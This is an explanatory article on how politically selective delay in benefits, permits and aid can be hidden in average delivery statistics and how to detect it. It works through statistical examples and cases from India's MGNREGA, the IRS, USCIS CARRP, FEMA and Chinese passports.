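# Detecting selective delay against dissidents and other small groups in benefit and service delivery data

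## What do delivery figures record, and how do they miss a delay that hits few people?

Offices that deliver pensions, wages, permits, passports and disaster aid usually report the average number of days to payment, the percentage of payments that arrived on time, and the percentage of entitled people who received anything. Selective delay is slower delivery to a chosen group of people who are entitled to the same thing on the same terms as everyone else. This target group may be dissidents, journalists, members of an opposition party or the residents of a single village, and outsiders may not know who is in it. The allocator is the office or automated system that decides whom to serve and when. Selective delay is hard to detect mostly because the target group is small compared with the number of people the programme serves. A national programme can keep a few hundred critics waiting for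 months and still accurately report that it paid almost everybody within a week.

Delivery figures depend heavily on when timing starts and stops. Time to receipt runs from a valid claim, or from a due date, until the person has the money, document or service. The on-time share is the percentage of cases that the allocator delivers within a stated limit, and take-up is the share of entitled people who receive the entitlement. A pending case is one that the allocator has not yet decided or delivered. It has no time to receipt yet, so statistics on completed cases exclude it.

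An official who wants to hurt critics might delay their claims instead of refusing them, mostly because a refusal is a document. It gives a date and a reason, it usually carries a right of appeal, and a judge may eventually read it. An unopened file contains no decision to appeal. Courts in many countries can order an office to decide a claim, but the claimant then has to complain about the lack of a decision, and the office can answer persuasively, and often truthfully, that everybody is waiting.

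India's Supreme Court considered administrative explanations for delay in a case about late wages under the national rural employment guarantee, which offers rural households 100 days of paid manual work a year. The scheme generated between 1 and 1.5 million pay orders on an average day, and a finance ministry note attributed the delays to infrastructure, shortage of funds and poor administrative compliance. Justice Lokur (2018) rejected these explanations in *Swaraj Abhiyan (VI) versus Union of India & Ors*, writing, "Bureaucratic delays or red tape cannot be pedalled as an excuse." He could rely on the scheme's statute, which requires payment within a fortnight. It is much harder for claimants to show that a wait has become unlawful when their entitlement has no deadline.

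Delay is also a serious punishment for people who live on the money. *Administrative failures in anti-poverty programmes and household welfare*, a working paper on the same Indian scheme, uses a model of household saving and spending to argue that a long wait for wages works like a tax on consumption and reduces what the household owns. This result comes from a model, but it fits what one would expect of a family with no savings.

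### A programme with a million payments

Suppose a benefit programme makes 1,000,000 payments a month. The mean time to receipt is 5 days, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the times spread around the mean, is 2 days. Suppose also that the times follow a normal distribution. This approximation simplifies the arithmetic, though it gives a few payments a negative waiting time. Now suppose the allocator delays the payments of 1,000 dissidents by 30 days each.

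Together, those 1,000 people wait an extra 30,000 days. Spread over a million payments, that is 0.03 days each, so the mean rises by 43 minutes, from 5.00 to 5.03 days.

The on-time share is barely better at revealing the delay. With a limit of 10 days, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the bell curve puts 99.38 percent of payments on time and about 6,200 late. The targeting makes nearly all the dissidents' payments late as well, which raises the number of late payments to about 7,200 and lowers the on-time share to 99.28 percent. Some programmes instead publish a percentile, the waiting time that a given percentage of cases stays below. The targeting raises the 99th percentile from 9.65 to 9.73 days, a difference of less than two hours, and the median, or 50th percentile, by under four minutes.

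| Published figure | Ordinary month | 1,000 people delayed by 30 days | The same 1,000 still pending, completed cases only | Slow month, no targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (days) | 5.00 | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.30 |
| Median (days) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.30 |
| On-time share, 10-day limit | 99.38% | 99.28% | 99.38% | 99.06% |
| 99th percentile (days) | 9.65 | 9.73 | 9.65 | 9.95 |

A target group can be much smaller than a thousand people. One disaster-aid case involved 11 skipped homes, and delaying 11 payments by 30 days would raise this programme's mean payment time by about half a minute.

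Random noise, in the sense statisticians usually mean, is too small to hide the delay. The standard error of a mean measures how far the mean would vary by chance if the same process ran again. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of payments. Here that is 2 divided by 1,000, or 0.002 days. The shift of 0.03 days is 15 standard errors, so an analyst who believed that only chance could otherwise move the mean would be almost certain that something had happened.

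Delivery times change from one period to the next for ordinary reasons that have nothing to do with targeting, such as a public holiday, a change in a bank's software, sick clerks or a budget that runs low in the last quarter. This is called baseline drift, and India's MGNREGA scheme has a lot of it. In *MGNREGA as a Technological Laboratory*, Bheemarasetti, De and colleagues (2025) followed 31.36 million wage transactions from the financial year 2021–22. They found that the share paid promptly fell when funds ran out around September, recovered somewhat after a fresh allocation, and fell again in February and March.

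If the invented programme's mean drifts by 0.3 days in an ordinary month, which is modest by comparison, the targeting raises the mean by only a tenth of that amount. The last column of the table shows a slow month in which the allocator treats everybody alike, and every figure in it is worse than in the month when the dissidents were delayed. A good month poses a bigger problem, because with a mean of 4.7 days for everyone else, the programme could delay its thousand critics and still report an on-time share of 99.50 percent, which is better than usual.

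Nor does patience help much. If each month's drift is independent of the last and has a standard deviation of 0.3 days, an analyst could average many months before the targeting began and many months after it. To bring the uncertainty in the difference down to half of the 0.03-day shift would take 800 months on each side, or about 67 years. (How large a delay a test can reliably find is a matter of statistical power, and it gets a good deal better once the analyst has two groups to compare within the same month.)

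The bell curve makes the delay look easier to detect than it would be in practice. With a mean of 5 days and a standard deviation of 2, fewer than one payment in a million would ordinarily take longer than 15 days, so a thousand payments at around 35 days would stand out to anyone who could see the individual payments. In real programmes, some payments take much longer than the rest for ordinary reasons, such as a misspelt name or a closed bank account. Business Standard reported in 2021 on a study of about 1.8 million transactions in the Indian scheme, in which 14 percent of payments took more than 30 days. At that rate, a programme of a million payments would have 140,000 that took more than 30 days, and the dissidents' payments would be somewhere among them.

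The usual summary figures are therefore poor tools for detecting selective delay, even when every number in them is right. Hospital waiting times present the same problem. *Effect of the UK government's 2-week target on waiting times*, a study of women with breast cancer in southeast England, calls the proportion meeting a target a poor statistic for the experience of the patients as a whole, and warns that medians can be insensitive to changes in the tails. Long delays that affect only a small target group fall in the tail.

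### Cases that never complete

The discussion so far assumed that the dissidents eventually got their money and that the programme counted their payments when they did. Suppose instead that their 1,000 payments are still pending when the statistics office closes the month, and that the office computes its figures from completed payments, since only those have a time to receipt. Its figures then cover 999,000 payments, with a mean of 5 days, an on-time share of 99.38 percent and a 99th percentile of 9.65 days, exactly as in an ordinary month. The total number of payments is 0.1 percent lower, but totals vary by more than that from month to month.

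Averaging waits over completed cases only also creates a perverse incentive. Paying someone who has waited 200 days raises the average, but her wait isn't counted if she is never paid. An allocator judged on this average therefore scores best by never finishing the slow cases. This incentive applies to a well-meaning manager with a bonus target as much as to a vindictive one.

Median waiting times calculated only from people already served can be far too short, as organ transplant data show. Schwab, Elmer and colleagues (2024), in *Selection Bias in Reporting of Median Waiting Times in Organ Transplantation*, followed 3,643 people who joined the Swiss waiting list between 2018 and 2023. The median wait among those who had received a kidney was 1.34 years, but the time by which half of everyone on the kidney list could expect a transplant was 3.10 years. Across the five transplant programmes,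 the median for recipients was between 38 and 61 percent too short. This happened without any falsification, because the sample included only people who had been served, and those who wait long are disproportionately still waiting.

The fix is to count the waiting time of open cases too. If a claim has been open for 40 days, its final time to receipt is unknown but certainly more than 40 days. The Kaplan-Meier curve, a standard tool in medical statistics, uses this information to give the share of people still waiting after any number of days. The curve starts at 1. On each day when somebody gets paid, the analyst divides the number of people paid by the number who were still in the count just before, subtracts the result from 1, and multiplies the running share by that difference. *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* writes this as a product of terms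 (1 − *d*/*r*), where *d* is the number of events on a given day and *r* the number "at risk".

In an example with five claimants, Ana received her money after 4 days, Ben after 5 and Dan after 8. When the auditor copied the records, Chloe had been waiting for 6 days and Eve for 40. A report on completed cases would cover only Ana, Ben and Dan. It would show a mean wait of 5.7 days and, with a 10-day limit, 100 percent of payments made on time.

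| Day | What happens | People in the count just before | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ana receives her money | 5 | 1 × 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 5 | Ben receives his | 4 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 6 | Chloe's record ends, still open | 3 | 0.60 |
| 8 | Dan receives his | 2 | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
| 40 | Eve's record ends, still open | 1 | 0.30 |

After 10 days, 30 percent are still waiting, so the estimated on-time share is 70 percent. The curve is needed because Chloe is neither on time nor late yet, and a simple count would require classifying her as one or the other. The curve includes her for the six days that the record covers and then excludes her. This assumes that her prospects from day 6 onwards resemble those of the people who had waited as long as she had.

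For the programme with a million payments, an auditor would take everyone whose payment fell due in a given month, whether or not the money has arrived, and plot the share still unpaid over time. The curve drops steeply around day 5 as usual, but then stays flat at 0.1 percent instead of reaching zero for as long as the thousand go unpaid. Including the unpaid cases also returns the on-time share to 99.28 percent, the same as when the thousand were paid late, so their effect on that figure is still too small to distinguish from baseline drift. The flat stretch is more useful, provided that the ordinary tail is thin enough for it to be noticed.

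An allocator with bad intentions could also hide a delay by striking people off the waiting list, because of how the figures treat those who leave without getting what they waited for. *Time on wait lists for coronary bypass surgery in British Columbia, Canada* follows a common convention and treats patients who left the list for reasons other than surgery as "censored", the term for a record that ends early, like Chloe's. Chloe, though, can still get her money. Suppose instead that the office strikes Eve off the list on day 7. The convention drops her from the count, so Dan is the only person left in it on day 8. When he is paid that day, the curve falls to zero, as if everybody had been served within 8 days.

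Schwab and colleagues avoid this with a competing-risks method, the Aalen-Johansen estimator, which counts each way of leaving the queue separately. For the five people, it gives 70 percent paid and 30 percent struck off by day 8. For Swiss kidney candidates after five years, it gives 71 percent transplanted, 15 percent still waiting, 7 percent dead and 7 percent taken off the list. The shares always add up to 100 percent. Schwab and colleagues found that the Kaplan-Meier medians for the Swiss data were only 2 to 12 percent too short, but Swiss doctors were not taking people off the list to improve the statistics. In a programme where somebody might be doing that, removals deserve at least as much attention as waiting times.

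### Who counts as entitled

Take-up measures whether people received an entitlement at all, so it can't reveal a delay that delivery times miss if the person is eventually paid. Someone who waits 35 days for payment still counts in full.

The take-up rate is slightly better at showing that people have given up than that they have been delayed. In the example programme, 1,250,000 people are entitled to the benefit and 1,000,000 receive it, so take-up is 80 percent. If the thousand dissidents stop trying, take-up falls to 79.92 percent. If the office also removes them from the list of entitled people, take-up is 79.98 percent, because they no longer count in either total. If the office removes them during a general clean-up that also deletes 10,000 people who were entitled but never claimed, take-up rises to 80.6 percent, even though the programme has become worse for a thousand people.

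Clean-ups of this kind are common. In the Indian scheme, every household needs a job card to get work, and officials have been linking the cards to Aadhaar, the national biometric identity number, to remove invented workers. Bheemarasetti and colleagues report from their fieldwork that a significant number of real workers lost their registration in the process. According to The Telegraph India's *MGNREGA employment drops steeply after Centre rolls out new rural jobs law*, in November 2025 the government also made an identity check by face or iris recognition a condition of getting work. LibTech India (2026), a research group, counted 115.8 million registered workers who had not completed the check, 45.4 percent of the total. Most of them had probably stopped working under the scheme anyway, but 9.5 million were active workers. No one has shown that these requirements were used to target people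 for their politics. But so many people can drop out of a denominator for seemingly routine administrative reasons that a few thousand deliberately chosen names among them would not stand out.

### India's fifteen days

Wage payments under the Indian scheme also provide the best-documented example of an official figure that left out part of the wait. The scheme ran for two decades under the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005 (MGNREGA). Workers had a right to their wages within 15 days after the muster roll (the attendance sheet for a spell of work) closed, and to compensation of 0.05 percent of the unpaid wage for each day beyond that. Unusually, the government also put individual transaction records online.

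A payment passed through two stages. In the first, local and state officials entered the attendance, measured the work, drew up the wage list and put two electronic signatures on a fund transfer order. In the second, the central government and the banks moved the money to the worker's account. The official system stopped counting delay at the second signature, and nobody owed compensation for any delay after that.

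*MGNREGA payout delays underestimated*, by Narayanan, Dhorajiwala and Golani, measures each wait up to the day the bank credited the account. It uses more than nine million records for 2016–17 from a random sample of 3,446 village councils in ten states. Only 21 percent of payments arrived within 15 days. The official system counts delay only up to the second signature, so it recorded part of the delay in 47 percent of the records and none in the remaining 32 percent, where the signatures came in time but the money did not. In one of the paper's examples, a muster roll closes on 5 July, the second signature follows on 10 September and the wages arrive on 20 October. The official delay beyond the 15 days is 52 days, but the full delay is 92.

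In *With Shifting Accountability on NREGA Payment Delays*, published in The Wire, the same three researchers examined 4.5 million transactions from the first half of the next financial year. They found that 32 percent of payments were on time, while the government claimed 85 percent. They also found more than 114,000 payments that still had not arrived, on average 94 days after the transfer order. A report that covered only completed payments would have left these out too, so the scheme's data show both ways that figures can miss a delay.

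The government largely confirmed this finding. The finance ministry acknowledged in August 2017 that the rules ignored delay after the transfer order, and the figures the government later gave the Supreme Court put on-time payments at 86 percent in the first stage and 43 percent in the second. The government argued that compensation was only for the inefficiency of state officials, and so ended with the transfer order. Lokur rejected this argument and held that a worker is entitled to compensation whichever level of government is at fault.

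The ministry then began to show second-stage delays in its online system, but it still led with the first-stage figures. Bheemarasetti and colleagues found that 94 percent of payments in 2021–22 cleared the first stage within 15 days, while second-stage delays stayed high and went uncompensated. That year the government had split wage payments into separate channels by caste category, which the ministry said was "for better accounting purpose". The central government completed its stage within the required seven days for 47 percent of payments to Scheduled Castes, 42 percent of payments to Scheduled Tribes and 33 percent of payments to everybody else. After adjustment for state, season and volume, the first two groups were each still about nine percentage points ahead of the third. The researchers attributed the delays to a shortage of funds, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone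 set out to punish the third group. But people who had worked side by side on the same site were paid at different times, in some cases more than a month apart, and the overall on-time share did not show this. The researchers could detect it because the job card records caste, though it does not record whom a worker votes for.

Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Among Worst Performers In Timely MGNREGA Wage Disbursal* reports the ministry's figures for 2025–26, given in reply to a parliamentary question. Nationally, 3.75 percent of wage payments were counted as late, and state governments generated 96.25 percent of transfer orders within 15 days. The two percentages add up to exactly 100, which strongly suggests that "late" still means a late transfer order and that the figures again leave out the time between the order and the worker being paid. The compensation figures also suggest that official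 data miss delays. Business Standard's *States owe ₹1.74 crore to MGNREGA workers in delay compensation* (2026) gives an official national total of 17.4 million rupees for more than two financial years. For 2021–22 alone, Bheemarasetti and colleagues calculated 399 million rupees in their sample, counting only delays by the central government. The years differ and payment may have become faster, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

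Even if the national figure of 3.75 percent is accurate, it averages places with very different rates of delay. The Navhind Times' *'Goa stands fifth in delayed MGNREGA wage payment'* lists 64.7 percent of payments as late in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, 48 percent in Manipur and 25 percent in Goa. Goa had 2,585 people working under the scheme that year, compared with nearly 100 million active workers nationwide. Even if all of Goa's payments were late, the second decimal of the national figure would not change.

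West Bengal is the case that comes closest to politics. Narayanan and his colleagues had already noticed in 2017 that when states did their part on time, the central government took about 53 days to pay workers there and 10 days in Madhya Pradesh. The Wire article calls the reason unclear. In March 2022 the central government stopped sending any money under the scheme to the state, which was then run by the rival Trinamool Congress. Millennium Post's *‘Over Rs 81,500 crore released to states, UTs under MGNREGA’* (2026) gives the official reason, that the state had not complied with central directives. The government's own platform recorded 14.6 billion rupees in unpaid wages there, and the party claimed 37 billion. Yet the compensation table that Business Standard reports shows nothing due in West Bengal for any year since 2024, presumably because the arrears date from before the years it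 covers.

In July 2026 the government told parliament, in a reply quoted by Deccan Chronicle, that it had cleared all "due and admissible" wage liabilities up to 2025–26. The word "admissible" may exclude West Bengal's arrears, which the government was still describing in March as subject to verification. A stoppage on a stated legal ground may be proper enforcement or selective delay against a whole state. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether the central government treated other states that broke the same rules in the same way, and delivery figures don't record that.

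## Where has politically selective delay been documented, and what exposed it?

The motive in West Bengal remains unresolved because nobody outside the government has a document that shows one. Investigators of four other cases, three in the United States and one in China, had written evidence that an allocator, or somebody working for it, treated certain people differently. Nobody found any of these cases by noticing an unusual average. The allocators picked people out by the name of their organisation, a suspected link to a security threat, a sign outside their house or where they lived, rather than from a list of named opponents like the list of petition signers that circulated in Venezuela.

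### Tax-exempt status in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, decides which organisations are exempt from tax. Charities apply under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code and may not take part in election campaigns. Groups that promote social welfare apply under section 501(c)(4) and may campaign as long as it isn't their main activity. The IRS therefore had a proper reason to look more closely at applicants that seemed political, but how it chose them and how long it kept them waiting caused a scandal.

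During the 2012 election cycle, several applicants for 501(c)(4) status complained that the IRS was singling them out for their politics by delaying their applications and asking for information it didn't need. Members of Congress raised similar concerns, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, investigated. Its May 2013 report covered 298 applications that the IRS had set aside as potential political cases. By December 2012, the IRS had approved 108 of them and denied none. Applicants had withdrawn 28, and another 160 had been open for between 206 and 1,138 days.

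The IRS had picked applications for review partly by name. Its staff looked for "Tea Party", "Patriots" and "9/12", names common among conservative groups formed around 2009, and for policy positions such as wanting to "make America a better place to live". According to TIGTA's follow-up audit, *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017), ineffective management let these criteria stay in place for more than 18 months. The 2013 auditors found no sign of significant campaign activity in 91 of the applications, nearly a third.

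The IRS was receiving more than 60,000 applications for exemption a year, so the 298 were about a quarter of one percent of two years' intake. If each had taken 600 days longer than it should have, the mean over all applications would have risen by only a day and a half. But 199 of the cases that the IRS later counted were (c)(4) applications, and it received only about 2,000 of those a year in 2010 and 2011. Among (c)(4) applicants alone, the same 600 days would have raised the mean by about a month. Computing a separate figure for each subgroup is called disaggregation. Here it would have required nothing more sensitive than the section number on the form, though it would not have shown which (c)(4) groups were waiting or why.

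Applicants' complaints prompted the audit. It was feasible because the IRS had kept a spreadsheet of the cases it set aside, so the auditors could pull the files and count the days of delay. A few days before the report came out, the IRS director in charge of exempt organisations publicly admitted that selecting cases by name had been "incorrect, insensitive, and inappropriate".

The same work was much harder in the 2017 audit, which had no such sheet. Congress wanted to know whether the IRS had treated other groups, including left-leaning ones, in the same way. TIGTA counted 259 criteria that the IRS may have used between 2004 and 2013 to pick out applications. Most were aimed at fraud, abuse or links to terrorism. TIGTA examined 17 of them, chosen mainly on the suggestions of congressional staff from both parties. These included "Progressive", "Occupy", "Green Energy" and successors of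 ACORN, a network of community organisers, as well as "We the People" and "Rally Patriots".

For 16 of the 17 criteria, the IRS could not identify which cases, if any, its staff had selected. TIGTA's auditors searched other records and found more than 900 potentially relevant applications. Of these, 181 showed evidence of political activity, but the IRS had handled 35 of them when the relevant criterion was not in use. TIGTA could confirm that the IRS had processed 83 of the remaining 146 because of the criteria, but it could not tell for the other 63. It also could not verify that it had found all the relevant cases.

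TIGTA's *Agency Statement On Audit Report* (2017) puts the number of affected organisations significantly below the 2013 figure, but notes that some of them also faced long delays and unnecessary questions. The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because an auditor without a case list can count only the organisations whose files happen to show why they were selected. TIGTA also learned of five of the 17 criteria late, from training materials that the IRS had not handed over during the first audit. The IRS objected to including criteria that had appeared only on a training slide, arguing that these had never been approved. That may be fair, but an employee who sees a name on a training slide may well act on it.

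People still dispute whether this was political bias or bad management. TIGTA did not assess the applicants' politics in 2013, but the IRS had done so privately in July 2012, from their names alone. It judged about three quarters of the 199 (c)(4) groups to be conservative and fewer than ten to be liberal or progressive. Among 84 (c)(3) applicants, slightly over half looked conservative and the rest had no obvious leaning. The Senate Finance Committee concluded in a bipartisan 2015 report that IRS management had been delinquent, that most of the groups set aside were conservative, and that some left-leaning applicants had also suffered long delays. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation the same year without charges, finding mismanagement but no evidence of a political motive. In 2017 the IRS apologised to conservative groups as part of a legal settlement.

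The lopsided counts could reflect political bias, or they could reflect a wave of applications from new conservative groups whose names staff used as a lazy shortcut. Comparing conservative and liberal groups that applied at the same time and campaigned about as much would help distinguish these explanations, but the counts alone don't provide that comparison. The audits do establish that the IRS selected groups by name and that many of them then waited for years, which is selective delay regardless of the staff's motives.

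### Security vetting of future citizens

Everyone who applies for US citizenship goes through background checks. Since 2008, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) has put some applicants through an additional process, the Controlled Application Review and Resolution Program (CARRP). USCIS created the program through internal memos, not under a law passed by Congress, and does not tell applicants they are in it.

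The fullest public description of the process is in *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a class action that applicants brought in 2017. An officer first identifies a national security concern. USCIS then checks its own records and the applicant's eligibility. If the person still seems eligible, it consults outside agencies such as the FBI, which can take from weeks to years. An officer decides the case only after these steps, and needs senior officials' consent to approve anyone with an unresolved concern.

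The threshold for entering CARRP is fairly low. Some applicants are on the government's terrorist watchlist, but an officer can also refer a case because of an "indicator" in the applicant's job, education, travel or associations, even if it falls short of what the agency calls an articulable link to a threat. In its data for fiscal years 2013 to 2019, USCIS classed the security concern as confirmed in 3 percent of the citizenship applications decided under CARRP and 13 percent of those still pending.

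USCIS handles a small percentage of citizenship applications under CARRP and eventually approves most of them, but they take much longer than others. One analysis in the court record found that decided CARRP applications had been pending about 2.5 times as long as other applications. Another put the average wait of certain CARRP applicants at 3.15 times that of routine ones. The government acknowledged in a brief that CARRP cases go more slowly. The 2.5 figure probably understates the delay because it excludes applications still pending. In a 2015 internal email, a USCIS employee explained that people on the watchlist "cannot be approved" and that some of their cases had therefore been pending for over three years.

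The class in the lawsuit had waited a mean of 881 days and a median of 588 days by August 2020. These figures cover only the slower CARRP cases, because the court defined the class as applicants subject to CARRP whose cases USCIS had not decided within six months. If six of ten applicants wait 100 days and four wait 600, the mean wait is 300 days, but the mean among those who waited more than six months is 600. The figures also understate the full waits of members whose cases were still open. Even so, very long waits were not confined to a handful of people, as more than 1,300 members had been waiting for over two years by March 2021.

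Freedom-of-information requests and litigation exposed CARRP. The American Civil Liberties Union described the programme in 2013, partly from internal documents, and the class action later forced the agency to produce memos, training slides and case data. Individual applicants could see only that they were waiting. Abdiqafar Wagafe, a Somali refugee, applied in November 2013, and USCIS did nothing to decide his case until February 2017, after he had sued. It then interviewed and approved him on the same day. Noah Abraham, an Iraqi refugee with leukaemia, applied in July 2013 and lost his social security benefits in 2015 because he was not yet a citizen. USCIS interviewed and approved him shortly after he joined the lawsuit.

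After the suit began, USCIS identified a large number of CARRP cases that were ready for a decision, and then decided 6,000 of them. For these people at least, unfinished vetting seems unlikely to explain the last part of the wait. These decisions are more telling than the quick ones the three named plaintiffs got after suing, which USCIS could have made for public relations.

US law lets applicants ask a federal court to step in if USCIS has not decided within 120 days of their interview. Wagafe went more than three years without an interview, so the 120-day period did not start during that time. An Indian worker whose wages stalled after the second signature was in a similar position.

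In January 2025 the court ruled for the applicants on one claim. It held that CARRP was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not properly reasoned through. The court found that USCIS had not explained why it adopted the policy or what evidence it had considered, and had ignored its duty to decide applications within a reasonable time. The applicants did not win judgment on their other claims, most of which lacked sufficient evidence. These included claims that USCIS held up applications because of the applicant's country of origin, added requirements Congress had never enacted, should have consulted the public first, and owed people notice and a chance to respond. But the court declined to rule for the government on the claim that suspending applications indefinitely violates due process, because the government had not properly argued the point.

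The delay is well established, but people still dispute the reason for it. USCIS describes CARRP as a way of handling security concerns. Its training materials say that national origin and religion do not indicate such a concern, though that sentence dates only from 2020. The applicants see CARRP as a secret second set of rules that mostly affects Muslims. It is also the least clearly political of the four cases. A regulation allows USCIS to hold an application during a relevant investigation, and such a wait is not selective delay as long as the same rule applies to everyone. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the long waits happened for this reason.

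### Eleven homes in Florida

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used to send crews door to door after a disaster to help people apply for aid. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton hit Florida in the autumn of 2024, during the presidential campaign, crew leader Marn'i Washington told her team to "avoid homes advertising Trump".

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's parent department, found in August 2026 that the crew had skipped 11 homes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FEMA crew broke law by skipping homes with Trump signs* (2026) gives the totals from his report. Crews canvassed 744,288 homes and other sites after the two hurricanes and made no contact at 555,374 of them, for reasons such as "private property" signs or concerns about safety. The non-contact rate was 74.618 percent, and it would have been 74.617 percent if the crew had reached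 the 11 homes.

The delay was also the shortest of the four. The crew first noted skipping a home over a political sign on 19 October, according to a passage of the inspector general's report in The Blaze's *DHS investigation confirms FEMA left Trump supporters to fend for themselves* (2026). On 19 November FEMA (2024) told a senator that its teams had gone back to the neighbourhoods, so the homes waited a month at most. It is unclear how much the skipped visits delayed any payments, because people could also apply online or by telephone.

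On 24 October, within days of the instruction, a Transportation Security Administration employee on loan to FEMA for the emergency reported it to managers there. They passed the complaint to FEMA's internal investigators on 28 October, who referred it the same day to the Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the ban on political activity by federal employees while on duty. FEMA's headquarters decided to wait for the investigation to finish. On 7 November it learned that screenshots of the instruction existed, the press reported the story the next day, and on 9 November FEMA fired Washington. The Daily Wire's *FEMA Official Ordered Relief Workers To Skip Houses With Trump Signs* quoted from the staff complaint and reported that until then she had only been moved to another county.

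In the House Oversight Committee's *DHS Inspector General Finds FEMA Employees Violated the Law by Skipping Homes* (2026), the chairman claims credit for exposing the affair, but the committee held its hearing on 20 November, nearly four weeks after the employee complained.

FEMA could have found out even sooner by reading its own files, which included a note from 22 October with the words "did not visit due to Trump flag". Government Executive's *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* reports that FEMA did not require senior officials to review such notes.

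Washington disputes the motive. She told reporters that her team avoided only homes that had both a Trump sign and some other mark of hostility, such as a warning that the owner would shoot trespassers. At one point she also said that she had been following orders. FEMA workers did face threats that autumn, after false stories about the agency had spread. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Office of Special Counsel found at least five team members had followed her instruction to skip homes with Trump signs where there was no actual safety problem. Rep. Bilirakis's office, citing sources inside FEMA, put the number at 20 or more.

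Two federal reviews reached opposite conclusions about whether other crews did the same. The first, which began under President Biden and continued under President Trump, found no evidence of a systemic problem. Cameron Hamilton, Trump's acting head of FEMA, reported this to Congress in March 2025 and later said that investigators had screened tens of thousands of records. The DHS Privacy Office (2025) then found that FEMA had recorded people's political beliefs and used them to skip homes "as far back as Hurricane Ida in 2021". Kristi Noem, then the DHS secretary, called the bias systematic.

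The evidence behind that claim is thin. According to the CNN reporter Cohen in *An investigation into FEMA didn't fit Trump's narrative*, the Privacy Office found roughly 100 field reports over four years of disasters that mentioned campaign signs or anything else it classed as political belief. Most of those were about gun signs, and fifteen mentioned Trump. If most of the notes by Washington's crew are among those fifteen, few came from the rest of FEMA. A few entries do look bad, such as one in which a crew described a house covered in pro-Trump and anti-Biden flags and recommended that nobody visit it. But the review did not show that the people concerned went without aid, and it is unclear how many of the homes a crew later visited.

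Deanne Criswell, who ran FEMA at the time, took the inspector general's figures as proof that the incident was isolated, since he had found 11 homes skipped for political reasons in more than 744,000 visits, all by one crew. She may well be right, and Hamilton's account supports her. But the ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because 11 is best read as a minimum. FEMA's rules did not require crews to explain why they skipped a home, and the inspector general could count these 11 because the crew wrote the reason down. If another crew had skipped homes for the same reason without recording it, those homes would have looked like the half a million other sites where crews made no contact.

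The inspector general could not determine whether crews had skipped homes for improper reasons in other disasters, and the question remains open mainly because the survey records that could settle it cannot be searched. He asked FEMA for access to those records in March 2025, and FEMA was slow to provide it. In September the contractor that ran the survey system shut it down because Noem had not acted on FEMA's request to renew the contract. A month later, Noem announced the Privacy Office's findings. According to an unnamed source quoted by The Blaze, FEMA still has an export of the data, but nobody can search it without a new system.

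The Privacy Act restricts what federal agencies may record about people's political expression, and the Privacy Office recommended, among other changes, replacing free-text notes with a dropdown list. That could make the next such case harder to find. The inspector general could not have counted these cases if crews had picked "unable to make contact" from a list.

Since then, the Trump administration has itself been accused of political favour in disaster aid. Democrats in Congress cite a media report that the president approved 89 percent of requests from states with a Republican governor and two Republican senators, and 23 percent from states under Democratic leadership. The gap of 66 percentage points is large, but the percentages do not account for differences in how bad the damage was. Cohen reports that the administration sped up money for Missouri while emergency funds for other states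 stayed frozen.

### Two tracks for a Chinese passport

Politically selective delay can also affect large groups. *One Passport, Two Systems* (Human Rights Watch, 2015) described two procedures that China used to issue ordinary passports. In most of the country, an applicant needed few documents and the office had to issue the passport within 15 days or explain why not. In areas where most people are Tibetan or Muslim, officials used an older procedure with far more paperwork and political checks. People there reported waits of up to five years, and some never got a passport.

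The Tibet Autonomous Region and Xinjiang, the two largest slow-track areas, had about 25 million inhabitants between them at the 2010 census, less than 2 percent of China's population. People were put on the slow track because of where they lived, whether they were a Tibetan monk with a record of protest or a shopkeeper who wanted to visit her sister in Nepal. Most of those delayed had therefore probably never criticised the government in public.

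If only one application in a hundred came from the slow areas, 99 percent of applications nationwide could still be processed on time. A table by prefecture would show the problem, because every application lists the applicant's place of residence. But it would miss people who had given up on applying, and there may be many of them in areas where people know that an answer takes years.

In this case the authorities' own written rules were the main evidence. Comparing the instructions for applicants in a Tibetan prefecture with those for Shanghai showed that the requirements differed, and interviews gave an idea of the waits. The typical delay is uncertain, because five years is the longest wait that people reported, not an average. A government can defend tighter checks in restive regions as a security measure, as USCIS defends CARRP, but that defence is weaker here because the slow track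 covered whole regions without any finding about the individual. Xinjiang eased its procedure in 2015, but the following year the authorities there began ordering residents to hand in their passports.

### What gave each case away

| Case | Group against the whole | Delay | What exposed it | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-exempt status | 298 of roughly 120,000 applications in two years | Up to 1,138 days, with 160 cases still open | Complaints by applicants and members of Congress | The IRS's tracking sheet |
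| CARRP | A small percentage of citizenship applications | About 2.5 times the usual wait | Freedom-of-information requests and litigation | Internal memos and case data produced in court |
| FEMA | 11 of 744,288 sites | A month at most | A complaint by an employee on loan | Screenshots and the crew's own notes |
| Chinese passports | Residents of Tibetan and Muslim areas, about 25 million in the two largest | Up to five years, against a 15-day limit | The authorities' written rules | Interviews with applicants |

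The right-hand column shows that this sample is skewed toward cases with written evidence. In each of the US cases, somebody inside the allocator wrote down whom to treat differently or why, and in China the rule itself was in writing. An official who gives the instruction by telephone, or who lets certain files sit, produces none of this evidence. Cases that never leaked are missing from the table, so it cannot show how common the practice is. The three American cases also don't mean that the United States does this more than other countries. It has inspectors general, courts that can order an agency to hand over its memos, and a press that can print them. A country without these might have many more cases but no documents that reveal them.

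## If the group is known, how many cases does a test need?

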